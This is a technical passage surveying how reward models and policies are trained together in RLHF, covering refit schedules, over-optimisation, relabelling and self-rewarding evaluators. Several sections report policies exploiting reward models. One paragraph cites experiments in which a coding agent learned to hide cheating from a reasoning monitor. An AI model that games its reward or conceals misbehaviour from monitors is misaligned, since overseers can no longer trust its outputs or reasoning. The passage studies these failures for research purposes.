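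The policy still affects how quickly the error shrinks, because comparisons between clips of equal speed give no information about $w$. And if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit does depend on the policy, which is why the straight-line reward model cycled.

### When the policy changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses models that change the data they will later be trained on. A traffic forecast does this if drivers avoid the roads where it predicts congestion. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to such a model if the data react weakly enough and the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The paper gives an exact threshold for how strongly the data can react, and shows that convergence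 can fail beyond it.

To illustrate the threshold, consider a reward model with one weight. Suppose that after the policy has adapted to a weight $w$, fully refitting the reward model gives a new weight of $1-sw$, where $s$ measures how strongly the policy's reaction shifts the best fit. Starting from 0 with $s=0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.63, and they converge to 0.67. With $s=1.5$, they are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, and the swings keep growing.

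A calculation that isn't in the paper shows that stopping each fit early can prevent this divergence. If $s=1.5$ and each refit moves the weight only halfway to its new best value, the weights are 0.5, 0.38 and 0.41, converging to 0.4. In this example, the weights converge whenever each refit covers less than 80% of the distance. Early stopping can therefore stabilise joint training even when there is no noise to overfit, because it keeps the reward model from changing too much in response to the latest behaviour.

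This works only if the policy reacts smoothly. In the straight-line example, the policy jumps from one end to the other whenever the slope changes sign, however small the slope is. Shorter fits would reduce the swings in the reward but not in the policy's behaviour. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies policies that change both their rewards and their environment. Its convergence result requires a regularised objective, and it requires the rewards and environment to change smoothly with the policy's state distribution. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theory to environments with very many states. With a finite number of samples, its guarantee also depends on how well the current policy's trajectories cover the environment.

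A stable policy may not be the best one. Suppose people tire of jokes, so that a response with a joke is worth 1 minus the share of responses that contain one, while a plain response is always worth 0.4. The policy is stable when 60% of its responses contain jokes, because both kinds are then worth 0.4. If only 30% did, the average value of a response would rise to 0.49. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier algorithms for finding only stable policies, and seeks an algorithm that finds the optimal policy.

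That goal makes sense when the policy changes what people value, as with the jokes. If the true reward is fixed and only the reward model's estimate of it moves, the goal would favor the policy that best steers the reward model's training towards high scores. A stable policy is probably safer in that case.

### Including the data in the gradient

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that the usual reward-model update leaves out part of the gradient. They treat training as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The inner problem finds the best policy $\theta^*(\phi)$ for a reward with weights $\phi$. The outer problem chooses $\phi$ to maximise the average of a measure $U_\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories $\tau$ that this policy produces. Leaving aside any penalty on the weights, the outer gradient is

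$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla_\phi U_\phi(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[U_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi\log\rho(\tau;\theta^*(\phi))\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of a trajectory. An ordinary fit uses only the first term, which treats the data as given. The second term accounts for how a change in the reward changes the policy, and therefore the data.

The second term requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward's weights. At the best policy, the gradient of $J$ is zero. Differentiating this condition gives

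$$\nabla_\phi\theta^*=-\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta}J\big)^{-1}.$$

For instance, if $J=\phi\theta-\theta^2/2$, the best policy is $\theta^*=\phi$, and the formula correctly gives a derivative of 1. The method assumes that the inner problem has a unique solution. Chakraborty and colleagues report an error of order $1/T$ after $T$ episodes. On simulated robotics tasks, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

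For preference learning, $U$ is the log-probability that the reward model gives to people's choices. The extra term in the full gradient could therefore favour a reward that keeps the policy producing some bad behaviour, because the comparisons are then easier to predict. If all the policy's clips are excellent and people can't choose between them, even a perfect reward model has an expected loss of 0.69 per comparison. If the policy mixes good clips with poor ones, so that people choose the expected clip 95% of the time, the loss can fall to 0.20. Krueger and colleagues warned of the same kind of incentive in models that influence their own data. The general PARL framework lets designers choose a different $U$, such as a separate measure of the policy's quality, which could avoid the problem.

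### Which assumptions large networks break

The assumption that the weights have a unique best setting fails for almost any neural network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, so every solution has many equivalents. The loss isn't strongly convex either, and it is often flat in some directions, in which case the inverse matrix in the PARL formula doesn't exist. Even when it exists, the matrix for a policy with a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, so a practical method can only approximate its effect.

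Some of these problems come from describing the policy by its weights. Under a KL penalty, a fixed reward has exactly one best set of response probabilities, given by the formula for $\pi^*$ in the fourth section. A large network might come close to these probabilities in many ways, but no theorem here guarantees that it will.

The convergence proof for adversarial imitation assumes fixed features, but a neural reward model learns its features during training. An update can also change the scores of behaviour missing from the latest data, so $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta_T$ could be large even when the reward hardly changes on the current policy's behaviour.

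Coverage is an even bigger problem for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A policy can't keep trying them all, and if each response is an action, a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of actions is meaningless in practice. Jali and colleagues outline an extension to function approximation, but their main result is for tables. For large networks, these theories are more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for setting a learning rate.

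### Do policy gradients suit a changing reward?

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods for their robustness to a changing reward, but didn't test that robustness by comparing algorithms. It is plausible because these methods train on fresh trajectories and score them with the latest reward model, so they stop using an outdated reward at the next batch.

Policy-gradient training can explore too little when the reward changes. TRPO, which they used for the robotics tasks, relies on limiting the size of each update to keep the policy exploring. With a fixed reward, it is often safe for the policy to give up poor actions gradually. When the reward changes, one of those actions may become the best, and the policy can't learn this without trying it. If the action's probability has fallen to 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that a batch of 1,000 attempts won't include it.

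An entropy bonus keeps the policy trying actions that currently earn less reward. If two actions' rewards differ by 1, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.2 leaves the worse action with a probability of 0.67% at the optimum. A batch of 1,000 attempts would then miss it only about once in 800 batches. The entropy bonus for TRPO was the only reinforcement learning setting that Christiano and colleagues changed from values known to work for ordinary rewards. They didn't report how much it helped, but the theory supports their reasoning, because the restarts in Jali and colleagues' method have the same purpose.

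Policy gradients are not the only option, since Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents coped with a changing reward using deep Q-learning.

### Value estimates that lag behind

Many policy-gradient methods also train a value network, or critic, whose estimates can reflect an outdated reward. Suppose an agent at a junction can enter a left room that gives a reward of 1 per step or a right room that gives 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the rooms have values of 100 and 50. An update to the reward model then cuts the left room's reward to 0.

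A critic often learns from one-step targets, which add the next reward to the critic's own discounted estimate of what follows. The left room's reward is now zero, so its target is $0+0.99V$, only 1% below the old estimate $V$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update lowers the estimate by only 0.1%. The left room therefore appears better than the right one for about 690 more updates. A critic trained on the full return under the new reward would need about 7 updates to correct this.

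An outdated value estimate does less harm if the method uses it only as a baseline, subtracting it from the full return. The baseline is the same for every action in a state, so its errors don't change the gradient on average and only make it noisier. Harm comes mainly when the method uses the estimate in place of future rewards.

### Relabelling old experience

A further problem for off-policy methods, which reuse experience from earlier policies, is that their stored rewards become outdated. The replay buffer keeps each past step with the reward it received at the time. If the buffer holds a million steps and the reward model changes every 10,000 steps, at most 1% of the stored rewards come from the current version.

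Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept stored rewards consistent with the current reward model by recalculating every reward in the buffer after each update to the model. They trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, and used a program to generate preferences from the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards clearly improved performance over ten runs with 1,400 comparisons.

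With the same number of comparisons, the complete PEBBLE method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO, but it didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with at least as many comparisons. These results are good evidence that joint training doesn't require an on-policy method. They are weaker evidence about which type of algorithm handles a changing reward better, because PEBBLE also explored without any reward before training began and chose its comparisons differently. When Lee and colleagues added the same exploration phase to the PPO version, it improved on two of the three tasks.

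Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but not the critic's weights, which reflect the old reward until further training changes them. In the junction example, the relabelled steps would give the critic the right target immediately, but its estimate would take hundreds of one-step updates to reach it.

### Slowing the reward down

Another remedy is to make the reward change more gradually. Qian and colleagues trained a reward model to reproduce an overall performance score, such as one that combines a car's safety, speed and lane-keeping. They kept a second copy of the reward network, called a target network, and updated it only periodically. The policy's reward was a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs. In a driving simulator, removing the target network lowered the policy's score and made the results more variable.

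Averaging old and new versions of the reward cancels part of a back-and-forth swing, but only delays a steady change in one direction. In an adversarial game, that delay can be harmful. If the driving policy trains on a copy of $w$ that closes a tenth of its gap to the current $w$ at each step, the spiral grows by about 2.6% per step instead of 0.5%, because the policy responds to an even older reward. Qian and colleagues' result came from fitting a fixed performance score, so it doesn't show that a target network would help a discriminator.

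### Keeping the comparison fixed

A reward can also move while the reward model is frozen, if it depends on comparing each response with others from the current policy. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that read two responses and write a judgment about which is better. One of its methods compares each new response with eight others, called anchors, and gives it 0.1 points for each one it beats.

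If the anchors came from the current policy, they would improve as the policy did. A response that beat six of ten anchors early in training might beat only four later, so its reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 although the text hadn't changed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore take the anchors from a fixed reference policy, arguing that moving anchors add a term to the gradient and make training less stable.

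The practical benefit may be smaller than this suggests. Training uses GRPO, so an equal drop in reward across all of a prompt's responses doesn't change the policy update. Fixed anchors can also become too easy to beat. Once every response beats all eight, they all earn 0.8 and the policy gets no signal.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tried comparing the current policy's responses only with each other. Fixed anchors did better in 16 of 20 tests without repeated voting, which covered five benchmarks, two sizes of reward model, and policies with and without written reasoning. Most of the differences were under two points. With the larger reward model and written reasoning, the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 was 39.4% with fixed anchors and 38.7% when responses were compared only with each other. An older method, which used the reward model's probability of preferring each response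 to the current policy's most likely one, scored 35.8%. So most of the improvement here came from rewarding wins instead of probabilities, and at most 0.7 points came from fixing the anchors.

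## How often should the reward model be refitted, and on which data?

Every refit requires new labels and changes the objective that the policy is optimising, but without refits the policy drifts away from the behaviour the reward model was trained on. Casper and colleagues describe the interval between refits as a trade-off. Collecting new comparisons too often wastes some of the information in the labels, presumably because the policy has barely changed and the new responses resemble the old ones. If a team waits too long, the policy reaches behaviour that the reward model scores unreliably.

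The team also has to decide whether to keep old comparisons, whether to train the reward model from its current weights or start again, and whether to return the policy to an earlier version after each refit.

### Spreading a fixed number of labels over a run

A rough calculation, which doesn't come from the literature, shows how the best interval depends on what happens to old comparisons. Suppose a team divides $N$ labels equally among $K$ refits and discards the old comparisons each time. Each fit then uses $N/K$ comparisons. Its random error shrinks with the square root of that number, and the policy moves a distance proportional to $1/K$ before the next refit. The total error is roughly

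$$a\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}+\frac{b}{K},$$

where $a$ sets the size of the random error and $b$ the size of the error from the policy's movement. The sum is smallest at $K=(2b\sqrt N/a)^{2/3}$, which grows with the cube root of $N$. A team with eight times as many labels should therefore refit only twice as often.

Frequent refits add much less random error if the team keeps all its comparisons. With 100 refits, discarding old comparisons makes the random error ten times as large as that of a single fit to all $N$ labels. Keeping them makes it less than twice as large, averaged over the run. This assumes that old comparisons are as useful as new ones, but they become less useful as the policy changes. Importance weighting is meant to correct for this.

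Labels don't have to arrive at a constant rate. In the 2017 Atari runs, about 5,000 comparisons followed the initial 500, at a rate that slowed during training. The schedule implies that about 1,450 of these came in the first 5 million of the 50 million frames and only 200 in the last 5 million. The reward model trained on the latest 3,000 labels, which by the end of the run went back to about frame 8 million. At a constant rate they would have gone back only to frame 20 million, so a slowing schedule keeps old behaviour in the dataset for longer.

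Christiano and colleagues could follow the schedule only approximately with human labellers, because contractors worked at uneven rates. They attribute irregular progress on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to one contractor's departure from the schedule. On Atari, training with human labels often worked only about as well as training with 40% fewer labels from a program. Uneven labelling may be one reason, because it can concentrate the comparisons in a narrow part of the state space, but human error and disagreement between contractors could also explain the difference. Each result with human labels came from a single run.

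A fixed schedule also can't adjust when a policy's behaviour suddenly changes. Casper and colleagues suggest monitoring the KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models. Neither signal requires new labels, but both can miss a problem, as earlier sections showed.

### Why the first fit comes before the first policy update

Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model for 200 epochs before the policy began to learn, so that an untrained reward model would not do the policy lasting harm. Their rescaling of rewards would have made such harm more likely, because it would have made the arbitrary differences in an untrained model's rewards as large as the differences in a trained model's.

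A later correction to the reward may come too late. In the two-response example from the fourth section, the gradient is $p(1-p)g$, where $p$ is the probability of the better response and $g$ is the gap in reward. With small, exact updates, the time needed to raise $p$ to 50% is proportional to

$$2\ln o+o-\frac1o,\qquad o=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This expression is 6.5 when $p$ starts at 20%. If an untrained reward has first pushed $p$ down to 0.1%, it is about 1,013, so learning takes 155 times as long even though the reward is now correct. The entropy bonus described in the previous section reduces this danger by keeping $p$ from falling so far.

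Two hundred epochs is far more than the one or two usual for language models. The adaptive penalty on large weights presumably limited the overfitting, and new comparisons soon outnumbered the first 500. Christiano and colleagues don't report an Atari run without this initial fit, so it's unclear how much the fit helped.

### Four rounds of refitting

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares several ways to refit the reward model used to train a language model. The experiments used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges and supplied the true reward. The 410-million-parameter policy had already learned from examples to follow instructions.

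In each of the four rounds, the latest policy first generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The large model labelled the pairs, and a small reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, trained on them for five epochs. The policy then trained against the small model for 6,000 steps of PPO. Most results are averages over eight random seeds. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the already weak one in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's experiments, so the penalty barely restrained the policy.

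| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds; an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant; latest round only | Keeping all of them did best. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest. |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average score of all rounds' models; lowest score among them; average of their weights | With the 70-million-parameter models, combining them gave no clear gain over the latest one. |
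| Policy's starting point | The original policy; a point part of the way to the latest policy; the latest policy | The original policy was the most reliable start, and the latest policy was the worst. |

When the experiment kept all the comparisons and reset the policy each round, the gap between the learned reward and the true reward shrank with each round. The true reward at a given KL divergence also rose, but the gains became smaller and, for most methods, had largely levelled off after three rounds. Every method still showed some over-optimisation in the fourth round.

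In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence for all three ways of choosing the comparisons.

Part of this improvement could come from having more labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and the first round here had only 1,000. But the runs that used only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse. In those runs, the first and fourth rounds had the same number of comparisons and started from the same policy, so the source of the comparisons must matter too. The experiments here don't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would show how much of the benefit could come from more labels alone.

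The large model also scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps. The experimenters rescaled both sets of scores and measured the difference between their distributions. The difference fell as the policy's responses became more like those in the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved past them. The rise was fastest in the first round but occurred in all four. This supports refitting before the policy moves far beyond the latest comparisons, although two reward models can have identical distributions of scores and still disagree about which responses are good.

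Larger reward models changed the result for combining rewards. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well by the fourth round as training on all the comparisons. Both methods run every past reward model during policy training, while keeping all the comparisons makes each new fit take longer. Over four rounds, one epoch per round adds up to 10,000 comparisons if the team keeps them all and 4,000 if it uses only the latest.

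### A fresh reward model or a continued one?

In these experiments, the reward model restarted from the same base network in every round, so it trained on old and new comparisons equally often. If it had instead kept its weights and trained for five epochs on all the data each round, then after four rounds it would have trained on the first round's comparisons 20 times and the latest only five times. The extra passes could make it memorise the oldest labels, which apply to behaviour the policy may no longer produce.

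Restarting the reward model's training at each refit may also remove errors that the policy has learned to exploit, as it perhaps did in Ackermann and colleagues' refits, but it can change the reward abruptly. Christiano and colleagues' reward model kept its weights and trained throughout the run, which changes the reward less at each update and suits frequent updates. Restarting is more practical when refits are days apart. This comparison is inferred from how the two procedures work, since the four-round experiments didn't test a reward model that kept its weights between rounds.

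### Why some policies did not recover

The worst runs continued from the latest policy and trained the reward model on equal samples of comparisons from each round. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons the same way but reset to the original policy improved the true reward in every round, so a better reward model wasn't enough to repair an over-optimised policy.

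*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* attributes the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy had concentrated its probability on too few responses. As in the calculation above, even an accurate reward model will rarely reward good responses if the policy has almost stopped producing them.

Starting part of the way towards the latest policy worked better. This method averages the weights of the previous round's starting point, $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$, with those of the trained policy, $\theta_{k-1}$:

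$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 0 resets the policy completely, and setting it to 1 continues from the latest version. Intermediate values keep some of what the policy learned but also some of the damage. The true reward rose steadily on average, but the method couldn't recover the seeds that had over-optimised most severely. Results were much better with the larger reward model, probably because the policy over-optimised less in the early rounds.

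Resetting the policy also has the drawback that it must learn everything again in each round, so its progress is limited to what one round of training can achieve from the same starting point. The reward model also has to guide the policy from the beginning, which is where many of the frozen reward models in the sixth section failed. Keeping the first round's comparisons should help, because they cover a reset policy's initial behaviour.

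Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that a reset isn't always necessary, since most of their policies kept improving over three stages without one. Each stage was fairly short, so training may have stopped before it did lasting damage. If so, a team can continue from the latest policy as long as it ends each stage early enough, and should go back to an older checkpoint when a stage runs too long.

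### Weekly rounds in 2022

In 2022, Bai and colleagues updated the reward models and policies for a large language-model assistant about once a week, using new human comparisons. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they wanted to correct reward models that were poorly calibrated at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range. They restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round.

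Comparisons sampled from the first policy include few pairs of high-scoring responses. Suppose only one in 20 of its responses is as good as a typical response from a later policy. Both responses would then be that good in only one of every 400 random pairs, or about 25 pairs in a dataset of 10,000. The reward model would have many examples of a good response beating a poor one, but very few that distinguish an excellent response from a good one. Most pairs sampled from the later policy would provide that information.

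### Adding penalties between refits

A team can also correct the reward during training without changing the reward model, as Baldo and colleagues do with a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one written penalty at a time, and only for a habit it finds in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current penalties, and the program subtracts 0.5 points for each one that applies. If no response in a step triggers a particular penalty, the program removes that penalty.

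The reward model stays frozen, but the total reward changes as the method adds and removes penalties. The method therefore has no refit interval for the reward model, only an interval between proposals. The proposals run in the background, so policy training doesn't wait for them.

| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
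| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties improved the best checkpoint as well as the last, so they did more than postpone the decline. In counselling, the language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and served as the benchmark's judge, which could have favoured the method. But with Kimi K3 as the judge, the advantage at step 200 was slightly larger, at 4.06 against 3.54.

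Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Nearly all the stories in the creative-writing run eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither pattern is harmful in a single response, so a person comparing two responses at a time might not object to it.

Penalties work best before a habit becomes universal. Training compared each response with the average of 16 responses to the same prompt, so a penalty that applies to all 16 has no effect. If 60% of responses to every prompt have the habit, the chance that all 16 share it is about 0.03%. At 99%, the chance is 85%, so the penalty has no effect for most prompts.

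The method can't prevent a habit from appearing, because it relies on detecting the habit in the policy's responses and on the language model recognising it as undesirable. A penalty may also hide the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in 2025 in which a monitor read a coding agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When training penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent could learn to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

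Baldo and colleagues also tried refitting the reward model using what they had found. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one. A policy trained with the new reward model again improved at first and then declined, but the habits it developed were mostly different from the earlier ones.

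This is evidence against relying on a single refit, but it is less informative about regular refits with new human judgments, because no psychologist labelled the new pairs. The preferred responses had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could reinforce any of that model's errors that the penalties didn't cover.

### Training the evaluator and the policy together

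Some recent systems update the evaluator whenever they update the policy. Wang and colleagues trace this approach from repeated rounds of preference learning to self-rewarding models, in which one language model both writes and judges responses. URPO combines reward modelling and policy training in a single step. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a response generator and a verifier together for reasoning tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes DeepSeek-V4 (2026) as using the policy itself as the reward model, guided by a written rubric. Kimi K2 (2025) also gets rewards by critiquing its own responses.

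When one network is both the policy and the reward model, every policy update can change the reward. The evaluator no longer lags behind the policy, but an update without outside information doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and can make its errors more like the policy's. For example, a model that overrates confident-sounding answers will write more of them, judge them favourably and learn from those judgments. Its evaluations will remain consistent with its behaviour, so nothing inside the training loop indicates the mistake.

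Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and policy can settle on a shared error when they adapt to each other without outside feedback. They cite URPO's finding that rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and conclude that human preference data is still necessary. Old human comparisons can help keep the evaluator's judgments from drifting, but they may not cover the policy's new behaviour.

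APO, another method in the survey, trains the reward model and policy against each other. The reward model adapts to the policy's latest responses without new human labels at every step, which should make any one weakness harder to exploit for long. But APO has limits similar to those of adversarial imitation. If the policy produces a response better than the existing examples, training the reward model against the policy could lower that response's score. The competition can also produce cycles, as in the driving example in the previous section.

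The objection applies to ordinary refits too, though less strongly. Human labels can correct errors that raters notice, but raters may also prefer a persuasive false answer that the reward model already scores too highly. More frequent refits would then add more comparisons with the same mistake.

### Choosing a stopping point on the current policy's responses

The usual held-out set comes from the same responses as the training data, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how well a reward model scores behaviour that appears later. Baldo and colleagues' two reward models had almost identical test accuracies, 78.48% before the refit and 78.61% after it, yet policies exploited both models in different ways.

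A better test uses comparisons of the current policy's responses, labelled by people or another source outside the training loop. A team can first test the existing reward model on each new batch. A large drop in accuracy since the last refit suggests that the interval between refits was too long. The team can then train the reward model on most of the batch and hold out the rest to decide when to stop the new fit. This procedure uses almost every label twice and always tests the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour.

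A small batch of pairs can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small difference between stopping points. If a reward model ranks about 70% of pairs correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points with 100 pairs and 2.3 points with 400. Testing two checkpoints on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 400 pairs, and the later checkpoint is right on 26 of those. Its measured accuracy is then 3 points higher, but two equally good checkpoints would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence for choosing between one epoch and two.

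Even this test measures the reward model only on responses the policy has already produced, and the policy will change again once it trains on the new reward. The test therefore needs repeating during the next round, especially if the policy is changing quickly.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted its judge's probabilities before training, using 1,024 answers written by other language models, and then froze the judge. It checked the judge against an answer key throughout training.

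The main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by estimated probability and compares the average estimate in each group with the share that are correct. Over the full training set, the first judge's error was 0.074. A second judge, which read probabilities from the same underlying model in the ordinary way, had an error of 0.141. Throughout the run, the first judge's average reward was slightly too low, at 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy.

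The result was different in another run that used only problems the policy mostly failed. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The change in problems probably mattered more than any change in the policy, since the original adjustment had used answers to problems of mixed difficulty. A test on those original answers would not have revealed the overestimate.

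The developers suggest adjusting the judge again with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They haven't tested this on the hard problems themselves, but on programming tasks 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The adjustment is very cheap because it fits only two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),$$

where $p$ is the judge's original estimate. As long as $a$ is positive, however, the formula never changes which of two answers scores higher. It can correct overconfidence but not a preference for the wrong answer, which would require retraining the judge.

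Ranking matters more than calibration for many policy-gradient methods, because they compare responses to the same prompt. When exactly one of the eight answers in a group was correct, the better-calibrated judge gave it the highest score 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge. But in 57% of all groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could make little difference. After training, the two policies scored 76.8% and 75.5% on held-out problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each run used only one seed, so the experiment can't show how much a better on-policy measurement helps the policy.

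The developers, who were testing their own company's model, didn't use these measurements to choose a stopping point either. The labels also took almost no effort to get because the task was mathematics. For counselling or creative writing, each check would require more human judgments, and a team would have to decide how many of its labels to use for testing the reward model instead of training it.
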